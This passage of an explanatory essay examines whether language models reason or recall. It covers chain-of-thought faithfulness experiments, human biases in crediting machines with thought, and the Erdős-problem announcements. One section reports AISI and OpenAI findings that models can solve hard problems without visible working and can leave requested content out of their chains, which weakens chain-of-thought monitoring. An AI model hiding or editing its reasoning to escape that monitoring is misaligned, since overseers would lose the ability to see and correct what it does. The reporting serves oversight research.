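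They run the comparison once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Write C for the earlier steps, s for the step under test, and C′ and s′ for the altered versions. If p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, then

score(s) = ½ ( |p(C, s) − p(C, s′)| + |p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)| ).

The second comparison detects useful repetition. Suppose a chain reaches 153 and then adds a check that 4×41 − 11 is 153. Changing only the check may have no effect, because the answer appears earlier in the chain. But if the earlier numbers are wrong, a model that uses the check can recover the right answer from it.

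In the study, a step counts as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning the change moved the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a standard set of competition-style problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. Nemotron3-Super-120B had the lowest share of the models, at nearly 30%. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some appeared to be self-checks.

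Deleting the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's reasoning steps left most of its accuracy intact, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The chains therefore mixed padding with steps that the answer depended on, and a reader has no obvious way to tell them apart.

The score probably understates how much the steps in a chain matter. It is based on the answer the model gives immediately after each step, so it can miss a step that only sets up a later one. Deleting steps from a finished chain can also understate their importance, because the remaining lines may still contain their results. But a further experiment suggests that much of the text was unnecessary. The team trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. The model's own chains for MATH problems then shrank from 732 to 488 tokens on average, while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

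A cruder test is to cut the written reasoning short and ask for an answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* does this with 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages. The researchers let models write their working, kept only the first part, and asked for a numerical answer. With all the working removed, a model with 32 billion weights was right on the first try about 20% of the time in English and several other widely used languages. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a much harder school competition, correct early answers largely disappeared.

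Some of the instant answers were memorized. The researchers took the questions that the model could answer without written reasoning and changed one number in each. Given ten attempts, the 32-billion-weight model still produced the old answer to 32% of the edited English questions. That figure is an upper bound, because about a tenth of the edits had not changed the right answer. When the researchers reworded the questions but kept the numbers, the model got 81% right. It had apparently recalled some answers and worked out others without writing out the steps.

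Another model in the study, Nemotron-32B, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning chain and then continued reasoning. In those cases, the later text may have served another purpose, but it did not produce the answer.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati attributes all this to "approximate retrieval". He told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model searches its training for reasoning-like text that fits the problem, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his account, the chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory. Related words may help, mainly by making the right continuation more likely, but they do not report an argument. Kambhampati thinks that accurately describing each step would be harder for a language model than making a good guess at the solution.

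On this view, irrelevant or empty text should sometimes work as well as a valid argument, as it did in the maze and dot experiments. Models should also do best in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on many worked examples. They should get worse as problems move away from those examples, because they have not learned a general procedure. The maze models fit this last prediction well. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one on mazes whose A* traces ran to between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. A model that had learned A* should do about as well on mazes with somewhat longer traces, but this one solved 67.8% of new mazes in the training range and only 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

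Other evidence fits the mumbling analogy less well. The words mattered a good deal in Gekhman and colleagues' work on recall, which comes closest to testing the analogy directly. Real thinking helped Gemini more than filler did, and wrong answers were more common when the intermediate facts were false.

The equations are harder for the hypothesis to explain. Their numbers were arbitrary, so the model is unlikely to have stored the answers, and its hidden activity showed it computing an intermediate value and using it. Kambhampati can reply that the model retrieves each small step, such as doubling 51, and combines them. This is plausible, but it gives up much of what made the hypothesis distinctive. People also use memorized tables to do arithmetic, and a system that recalls a suitable step, applies it to a new value and chooses the next step based on the result meets Nwadike and colleagues'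 definition of reasoning.

The remaining claim is about reliability. If models stitch together familiar pieces, they should break down on problems that are longer than anything in training or built differently, whereas models that have learned a procedure should keep solving them. Kambhampati's prediction would fail if models kept their accuracy as such problems grew, or if changing a written intermediate value changed the later steps and the answer exactly as the mathematics requires. A long, correct proof of a previously unproved statement would also count against it, unless "retrieval" is taken to include any new combination of known moves. Kambhampati does not deny the models' successes, and he told Quanta Magazine that he does not regard his case as closed.

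### The case for taking the working seriously

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the sceptics are studying the wrong thing. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta Magazine about the model that, in May 2026, solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. He said anyone could look at the chain of thought because OpenAI had released it. He also dismissed an earlier Apple study of models failing at puzzles, attributing the results to training quirks in obsolete systems.

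Bubeck has a point about the models. Most experiments on chains of thought use open models, often small ones, and the researchers the magazine interviewed accepted that their results may not carry over to the leading commercial systems. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of their reasoning models private. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, includes the same complaint about commercial products. In this case, OpenAI released a summary rewritten by two human experts with the help of another OpenAI model. Mathematicians can judge the proof on its merits, but the summary is poor evidence of how the model found it.

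A better defence of machine reasoning is that a model may go through a series of connected steps even if its written chain leaves things out. A shopkeeper may work out change by counting up from the price, then tell a customer it was done by subtraction. The description is wrong, but the shopkeeper still worked out the change. People also often explain their choices badly, which doesn't show that they chose at random. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which models relied on a hint in the question and, in some settings, mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The omission makes the chain a bad report but doesn't show what the model did with the hint.

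This argument is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with Bubeck's. If a chain can be badly incomplete while the reasoning is real, then a humanlike chain is weak evidence that the model reasons as a person does. Showing that the steps took place requires other evidence, which Brauer and colleagues have supplied for a few simple calculations. Nobody has done anything comparable for a research-level proof.

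### Harder problems without visible working

In late 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Recall may account for some of the answers if similar problems were in the training data, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large jump.

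Better basic training seems to be the main reason models have improved at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models do this better when the underlying model is better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with text prediction.

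These findings make part of the truncation study from the start of the year out of date. In that study, instant answers to competition problems had almost disappeared. If a model answers a hard problem without a chain of thought, that is now a weak hint that it recalled the answer. It used to be a fair hint, because the models available then could do little else in one go.

A convincing chain of reasoning is also weak evidence, both because models write surplus steps and because they can, to some extent, control what they include. According to 凤凰网, AISI's researchers asked models to leave certain content out of their chains, and recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. Neither result shows how often models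 edit their chains without being asked.

Checking a derivation line by line, as with the domino count, shows whether the argument is valid but not whether the model used it to reach its answer. To find that out, researchers have to alter the written reasoning or the model's internal activity. People who use a commercial chatbot usually see only a summary of the reasoning and none of the internal activity.

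## Why people take quick recall for thought

Most users can judge whether a model reasoned only from its answer. Wayne Joubert did this in *Can AI models reason*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, written just after OpenAI released the full version of o1. He was responding to the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues made famous as a name for systems that repeat their training data without understanding it. Joubert had received valid answers to technical questions so obscure and detailed that he found it hard to believe any training data contained them in exactly that form. He concluded that the models do more than plain retrieval, but left open whether to call it reasoning.

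Joubert's argument rests on three premises: the answers were right, the training data did not contain them in that form, and producing an answer in a new form takes more than retrieval. He was able to judge whether the answers were right. Producing a new form does take more than copying, but it may take very little more, since models can recall a fact in wording they have never seen. The argument depends mostly on the claim about the training data, and his evidence for that claim was the obscurity of the questions. He adds that training compresses text and so creates connections that the text did not contain. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish that these answers depended on such connections.

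Joubert's cautious conclusion is probably right. Many readers go further and conclude that the model must have worked the answer out.

### Knowledge and reasoning in people

People draw similar conclusions about each other, with good reason. Someone who knows an obscure fact often has wider expertise. *What's in a Name?*, a study of conversation, gives the example of a speaker who knows the name "viol da gamba". Experts also tend to be more skilled. *Close is clever! Spatial proximity shapes expertise attribution* cites research in which experts have better memories and solve problems better than laypeople.

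Psychologists have studied a more general version of this link. In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into two kinds. Fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations in new or old material. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field, which a person acquired through fluid ability but can now use without fresh insight. In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) uses the two men's letters to argue that Cattell adapted the idea from Donald Hebb. Hebb had written that a superior response may require intellectual power for its first appearance, "but not necessarily for its persistence". Today, tests typically measure crystallized intelligence with factual questions and fluid intelligence with puzzles made of shapes.

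People who score well on tests of knowledge also tend to score well on tests of reasoning. Bryan and Mayer (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences*, pooled 60 articles and found an average correlation of 0.52 to 0.66 between different mental abilities, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In their *Technical Supplement* (2020), they report 0.77 for fluid intelligence and knowledge, but warn that some of the models behind this figure inflate correlations. The link between fluid intelligence and school skills is weaker. Peng, Wang and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis on the Relation Between Fluid Intelligence and Reading/Mathematics*, combined 680 studies of more than 370,000 people and found correlations of 0.38 with reading and 0.41 with mathematics.

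If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.77 means that someone with above-average knowledge has a 78% chance of above-average fluid intelligence. The chance is 63% at a correlation of 0.4 and 50% with no correlation. A listener who hears one knowledgeable remark and assumes the speaker reasons well will therefore be right more often than not, but will still often be wrong.

Cattell proposed that knowledge and reasoning are linked because people invest their fluid ability in learning, so knowledge is partly a record of past reasoning. The evidence for this explanation is less clear than the evidence for the correlation. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart. Pupils with higher fluid intelligence at the start did not gain significantly more knowledge over the year,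 and earlier long-term studies had given inconsistent results. A listener can use the correlation to judge people without knowing its cause, but to apply it to a machine, the listener needs some reason to think that whatever links knowledge and reasoning in people also links them in the machine.

The link can break even in a person. Hebb tested R.M., a 30-year-old man, eight years after a surgeon had removed his right temporal lobe to treat epilepsy. R.M. scored about 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on nonverbal tests, one of which he failed completely. Hebb remarked that without the nonverbal tests, R.M.'s manner and conversation might easily have persuaded an examiner that his intelligence was unimpaired.

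### How a wide memory changes the odds

Language models learn from far more text than any person could read. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 550 million words in fifty years. It would take more than 10,000 such readers to get through ten trillion tokens of training text in that time. Because people can read so little, what they have read reveals something about their interests and training. A model learns about the viola da gamba along with everything else on the web, so its knowledge of the instrument isn't evidence of a particular interest or training in music.

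Larger and better-trained models tend to recall more rare facts and also to reason better, so a correct answer to an obscure question is some evidence that a model is capable. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasoned its way to that answer.

A little arithmetic makes the difference clear. Suppose an observer is considering two explanations for a correct answer: either the system can work such answers out, or it can only recall them. By Bayes' rule,

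odds after the answer = odds before × P(correct | reasoner) / P(correct | recall only).

Suppose, for illustration, that a reasoner would get the question right with probability 0.8, and that someone with an ordinary human memory who can only recall would get it right with probability 0.01. A correct answer is then 80 times as likely from the reasoner. An observer who started out thinking reasoning and recall equally likely should now be about 99% sure that the answer came from reasoning.

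Suppose the recall-only system now has a memory that covers most published text, so that it answers correctly with probability 0.7. The ratio falls to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14 to 1, and the undecided observer should be only 53% sure that the system can reason, even though the answer and the reasoner's ability haven't changed. It would take 33 such correct answers to provide as much evidence as the single answer did at first. Even that number assumes the answers are independent, and they aren't if one enormous memory could supply them all.

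For some questions, a correct answer is evidence that a system recalled the fact rather than reasoned its way to it. Nobody could deduce who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. If a reasoner without the fact in memory would guess the name with probability 0.001, and a system with a wide memory would recall it with probability 0.7, the second is 700 times as likely to answer correctly, so a correct answer strongly favours recall. Facts like this can impress readers most, because readers could not have worked them out themselves, however intelligent they were.

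The probability for recall depends on what has been published and how well the model learned it, so an observer can't directly see whether it should be 0.01 or 0.7. An answer that appears in no paper looks the same to a reader as one in a paper the reader has never come across. A specialist who knows the paper will use 0.7 and end up at 1.14 to 1, while a newcomer will use 0.01 and end up at 80 to 1, even if both apply Bayes' rule correctly. Specialists can also miss papers, as happened to the people who announced solutions to Erdős problems in October 2025.

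Readers can allow for not knowing whether an answer is in print. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that it is, in which case the model would recall it with probability 0.7. In the other 90% of cases, the probability stays at 0.01. The average is 0.079, which reduces the ratio from 80 to about 10. Even a modest suspicion that the answer is in print therefore makes the argument from obscurity much weaker.

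Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from one answer to others. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. They updated selectively, much as they might when judging a person. A person's success in college physics, for example, suggests competence in elementary mathematics.

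Such expectations can fail for a model with an unusual mix of abilities. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees it succeed at multivariable calculus will trust it with the other two. In their analysis, when mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers made people overconfident. Those models were of GPT-4's generation, and newer ones may have fewer such gaps.

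### What speed, length and tone do to a reader

In a recent experiment, people rated fast AI replies as slightly less thoughtful than slower ones. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes how 240 people in the United States used GPT-4o for tasks such as inventing a slogan or advising a distracted colleague. The first words of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. On a seven-point scale of thoughtfulness, the 2-second replies averaged 5.76, compared with 6.09 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20. Delay accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in these ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.037). It had no significant effect on how well people thought the assistant had understood the task, or on how much they trusted it.

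The delays were artificial. The software requested a reply immediately and held it back until a set time had passed, while the user saw a pulsing cursor. Even so, 43 of the 140 participants who noticed a delay described it as the AI thinking or processing.

Interviews and comments from other users fit this result. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot display its thinking often took the time it spent as a sign of effort, and those using a version designed to give expert advice said they trusted it more. But *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that people rated slower virtual characters as less competent and less engaging. People may judge a pause more harshly in a live conversation than in a text chat.

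None of these experiments gave people an obscure fact and varied how quickly it arrived. Speed may impress people mainly when they know how long they would have taken to find the same answer, but that is a guess. There is little evidence so far that speed alone makes an answer look like thought.

The evidence on explanations and tone is better. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

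People also seem to pick up a model's confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people in which participants who saw a model's answers along with its stated confidence appeared to become substantially more confident themselves. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which words such as "definitely" increased trust even in wrong answers, while "might" and "perhaps" reduced it.

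Not every change in presentation has an effect. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), 99 people rated responses with different kinds of explanation, and their ratings of competence, usefulness and trust did not differ significantly (p-values of 0.86, 0.92 and 0.60). Some participants said they trusted a response because it lacked an explanation, while others distrusted it for the same reason. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

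Most of this research measures trust or perceived accuracy, not whether people believe that a system reasons. People can trust a railway timetable without supposing that it thinks. Long, confident answers probably make readers too willing to believe what a model writes, but these experiments mostly don't show whether such answers also make readers believe that the model thinks.

### ELIZA and wishful mnemonics

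In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found that a simple program could give an impression of understanding. His program ELIZA, which he described in 1966, could imitate a psychotherapist without any store of facts. It looked for keywords in what the user typed, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the result into a stock reply. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA replied "your boyfriend made you come here", as if encouraging her to say more.

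In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and certainly knew it was a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. ELIZA gave people the impression that it had a mind without recalling any obscure facts. A modern chatbot has the same conversational manner and can also recall far more facts than its user, so the user has two reasons to imagine that it has a mind.

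Also in 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues that they could fool themselves by giving their programs flattering names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted by Quanta Magazine, he imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes what is yet to be proved. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still persuade anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

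Terms like "reasoning model" and "thinking mode" may encourage people to take quick recall for thought. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, told Quanta Magazine that many people in the field claim abilities for their systems on the assumption that the claims will eventually come true. "That's not science. That is investment," he said. The magazine's essayist is more forgiving and compares such terms to "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that an engine contains horses. The comparison works only if people don't draw conclusions from the name. Drivers know what an engine is, but most users have no idea what a model is doing beyond the word "thinking" on the screen.

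Human-like wording may have less immediate effect on public opinion than critics fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 people read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. In one version, nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared changes in opinion on 13 measures, including the risk of losing control of AI and whether it would replace doctors. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A single reading session can change opinions, since another 97 people who read articles about the dangers of AI came to see its effect on society as clearly more negative.

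The study tests only part of McDermott's warning. Hou and colleagues did not ask whether AI understands or reasons, and they note that years of exposure might have an effect that one session did not. McDermott also worried mainly about researchers, who choose the names and then design experiments with them in mind.

### The opposite mistake

Weizenbaum also observed in his 1966 paper that people can quickly lose respect for a program. Once someone explains how it works, he wrote, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curiosities. This was fair to ELIZA, because a list of rules fully explained it. It is less fair to dismiss a language model because it "only predicts the next word", since that phrase describes the model's output but not what the model has to compute to predict well.

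Critics can also read too much into a failure. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took a 2025 Apple study as evidence that even reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond the kinds of problems in their training. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The result was evidence that the models could not reliably follow a long procedure. But it was weak evidence that they just look things up, since many textbooks explain how to solve the puzzle. Reasoning models soon reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one later solved the unit distance problem.

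The odds calculation applies to sceptics too. Remembering a lot makes a correct answer more likely only if there is something relevant to remember. If specialists have looked for a proof for decades and found none, the chance that a system limited to recall will produce a correct one might be 0.001 rather than 0.7. With the reasoner's probability still at 0.8, success would favour reasoning by 800 to 1. The reasoner's probability would also be lower for a very hard problem, but the ratio could still be large. A sceptic who assumes that recall could have produced every success equally well gets a ratio of 1 each time, so no achievement could count as evidence of reasoning.

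Sceptics are often accused of moving the goalposts when they demand a new test each time a machine passes the old one, but sometimes they are right to do so. Many people once thought that championship chess required something like human thought. Then, in the 1990s, a computer beat Garry Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Quiz questions also lost some of their value as a test when IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In both cases people learned that a machine could succeed without the ability they had meant to test, so they were right to give success less weight.

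A new standard is harder to justify when the only thing that has changed is that a machine met the old one. The meaning of "stochastic parrot" has also narrowed. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors on the original paper, has since made clear that the phrase does not apply to whole AI systems. That distinction is reasonable if software outside the model does the work in question, for example by checking a proof, but it does not explain a success by a model working without such help. A critic who says that an answer must have been in the training data is making a factual claim, and should be able to say where the answer was published, or at least why it probably was.

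## Published solutions announced as discoveries: the Erdős problems

The mistaken announcement of October 2025 concerned problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, some with prize money. Mathematicians discuss these problems on a public website, so there is an unusually full record of what each AI system produced and which older papers turned up afterwards.

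### What "open" meant

Erdős scattered his questions across papers and letters, and their solutions are scattered too. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, had trouble tracking which problems had been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that he began collecting the problems in early 2023 and put a couple of hundred on a website that he thought nobody else might use. By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open". A year later, Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* gave the figures as 1,221 problems, 645 of them open.

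On this site, an "open" problem was one that Bloom knew no solution to, not necessarily one that nobody had solved. In a disclaimer on the problem pages, he explains that the status reflects his current belief, that he may have missed relevant papers, and that readers should search the literature themselves before putting serious work into a problem.

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, had learned this kind of caution as a graduate student. He spent some time on one of Erdős's problems and recommended it to other students, then came across a 1976 paper that had already solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify the problem, so it would not have helped anyone searching for it.

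A reader who takes "open" to mean unsolved will assume there is almost no chance that a solution has been published, but under Bloom's definition the chance is well above zero.

### October 2025

One evening that month, Sawhney was browsing the site and noticed problem 339, which seemed too approachable to be unsolved. It concerns a set of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members of the set. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers. Sawhney told Scientific American (*Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*) that in the past he would have searched Google until he found a reference. This time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him one.

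Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. They describe their search in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). For every problem marked open, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. The references were generally accurate, and they saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a reference.

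The first public descriptions were accurate too. On 11 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 (the quotation marks are his) by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". But Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that all had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes all three posts.

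Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that he had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post. Bubeck had made a similar claim. According to Gary Marcus's *Erdosgate*, Bubeck deleted it the next day and said people had misunderstood him. Bubeck later said he had been excited about how such tools help researchers navigate existing knowledge. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, did not believe him.

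"Found a solution" can mean either working out the answer or looking it up, as a student might in the back of a textbook. The Decoder, a technology news site, criticized Bubeck for using the phrase when he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. The criticism is fair, since his own post a week earlier had made the difference clear. Weil's description of the ten problems as "previously unsolved" was false on any reading.

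Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for publications, and it supplied them, but people made the mistake when they described the results.

### What the search involved

Some of these papers would have been very hard to find with an ordinary search engine. Problem 1043 is about the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. Erdős and two co-authors asked in 1958 whether the region always has a shadow of length at most 2 in some direction. Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961 with an example whose shadows are all longer than 2.386, but he put it in a brief comment between two theorems, and the published review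 of his paper did not mention it. Most of the work behind the comment was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

For problem 515, about integrals of a function along a path to infinity, GPT-5 found a 1984 paper that proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. For problem 750, GPT-5 had to add a step. Erdős wanted a certain kind of network in which every group of m points contains nearly m/2 points with no links between them. A 1982 paper describes networks in which nearly all of the m points can be split into two sides, with no links within either. Without being prompted, GPT-5 added that the larger side must then contain nearly m/2 unlinked points, which gave a partial result on the problem.

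The examples support a more modest claim than Bubeck and colleagues' statement that this work required "a genuine understanding of mathematics". Matching a question to a theorem that is worded differently is close to what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension, and the deduction in problem 750 is a very short piece of reasoning.

The search was still useful. In the 20 months before September 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved. Scientific American reported that AI tools then helped move about 100 more between October and early February, mostly through literature search. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao also started posting failed AI searches, which are some evidence that a problem really is unsolved.

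### Seven hundred problems

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind tried to solve every Erdős problem still marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report both the failures and the successes in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. The team used Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia attempted 700 problems, and its built-in checker passed 212 of the answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

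They found fundamental errors in 137. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes the website or Erdős had misstated the problem. More often, Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because it had not been given the site's conventions. That left 13 meaningful answers, which the team sorted into four categories.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
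|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first correct solution the team knew of | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Gave the first known correct answer to one part of a problem | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Gave a correct solution that people later found in the literature | 397, 659, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Found that a published paper had already solved the problem | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

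Five answers therefore seemed new, and eight were already in the literature. Calling this a success rate of 13 in 700 would be misleading. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that the 13 include papers that Aletheia merely located, and the 700 include problems that were never really open.

The team judged that none of the five seemingly new results would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students. Aletheia's answer to problem 652 still depended on recall, because it was a short deduction from a known theorem about points and curves. Aletheia got the theorem's exponents wrong and cited a 1992 result that the team could not find. The mathematicians repaired the proof with the correct version of the theorem, from a 1998 paper.

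### Why novelty took longer to check than correctness

The DeepMind team's slowest step was checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question. At one point they had nine apparently new solutions. The number fell to five as they searched further and consulted outside experts, each time because of an older publication rather than an error in the mathematics.

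Problem 397 shows the difference. Write c(m) for the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, so that c(2) = 6, c(3) = 20, c(4) = 70 and c(6) = 924. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of different numbers of this kind are equal to each other. Aletheia answered no, with a rule that gives a new equality for every whole number k from 3 upwards:

c(k) · c(2k − 2) · c(8k² − 8k + 2) = c(k − 1) · c(2k) · c(8k² − 8k + 1).

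For k = 3, the rule gives c(3) · c(4) · c(50) = c(2) · c(6) · c(49). On the left, c(3) · c(4) is 1,400, and on the right, c(2) · c(6) is 5,544. The two sides match because c(50) is exactly 3.96 times c(49), and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544. A few lines of algebra prove the general rule.

Essentially the same question had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a fact no one could discover through algebra. Someone on an online forum had called it "too easy". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, working with another AI tool, later produced the same construction as Aletheia. Both systems may have learned it from the same web pages, or it may be the natural way to solve the problem.

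A mathematician can check a proof with only the proof and some background knowledge, but showing that it is new requires ruling out an earlier version anywhere, including in other vocabulary, in another language, or as a special case of a broader theorem. A search that finds nothing only makes novelty more likely, so Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They think it highly plausible that people found even the remaining solutions years ago but never considered them worth publishing.

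Human mathematicians rarely announce results that turn out to be already known. The team suggests that this happens often with AI and the Erdős problems because many of the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them. They write that the right expert could have easily settled any of the questions.

### A proof on Christmas morning

Problem 333 led to a second false announcement, this time from two enthusiasts in their early twenties. Kevin Barreto was a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price had dropped out of college. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were.

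The problem concerns sets of whole numbers whose share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. It asks whether every such set A lies within the sums of pairs from some set B whose count up to N becomes negligible compared with √N. The answer is no. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely on its own.

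A few hours later, another user pointed out that the answer follows from a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman. Erdős had apparently listed the question in 1980 without noticing that he had already settled it. Barreto accepted the correction and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching," he wrote.

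The DeepMind team was able to correct him quickly because Aletheia had found the paper earlier that month. Aletheia's answer went through the 1977 argument and cited the source only in the last line. Without that line, the answer would have looked like an original proof.

The 1977 paper shows that the result was not new, but not whether GPT-5.2 recalled its proof or worked it out.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

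The DeepMind team tried to tell rediscovery from copying by reading Aletheia's logs. The logs would record whether the system had opened the earlier solution, but not what the model had learned in training. Feng and colleagues call the resulting risk "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that an AI reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source.

They consider problem 1089 a very likely case. It asks how many points in d-dimensional space guarantee at least n different distances between them. In three dimensions, four points can all be the same distance apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but five cannot, so five points guarantee at least two distances. Erdős wanted to know how this number grows with the dimension. For any n of at least 2, the number divided by d^(n−1) approaches 1/(n − 1)! as d increases.

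Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had given the answer in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never opened that paper, so its solution counted as an independent rediscovery under the team's rules. But the paper's 1983 sequel came up many times in Aletheia's written reasoning, and its proof relied on the sequel's main theorem.

Scientific American reported that Gemini had found the remark. According to the team, human experts found it after Aletheia had produced a solution. The journalist mistook what may have been a derivation for a search, the reverse of the mistake in October.

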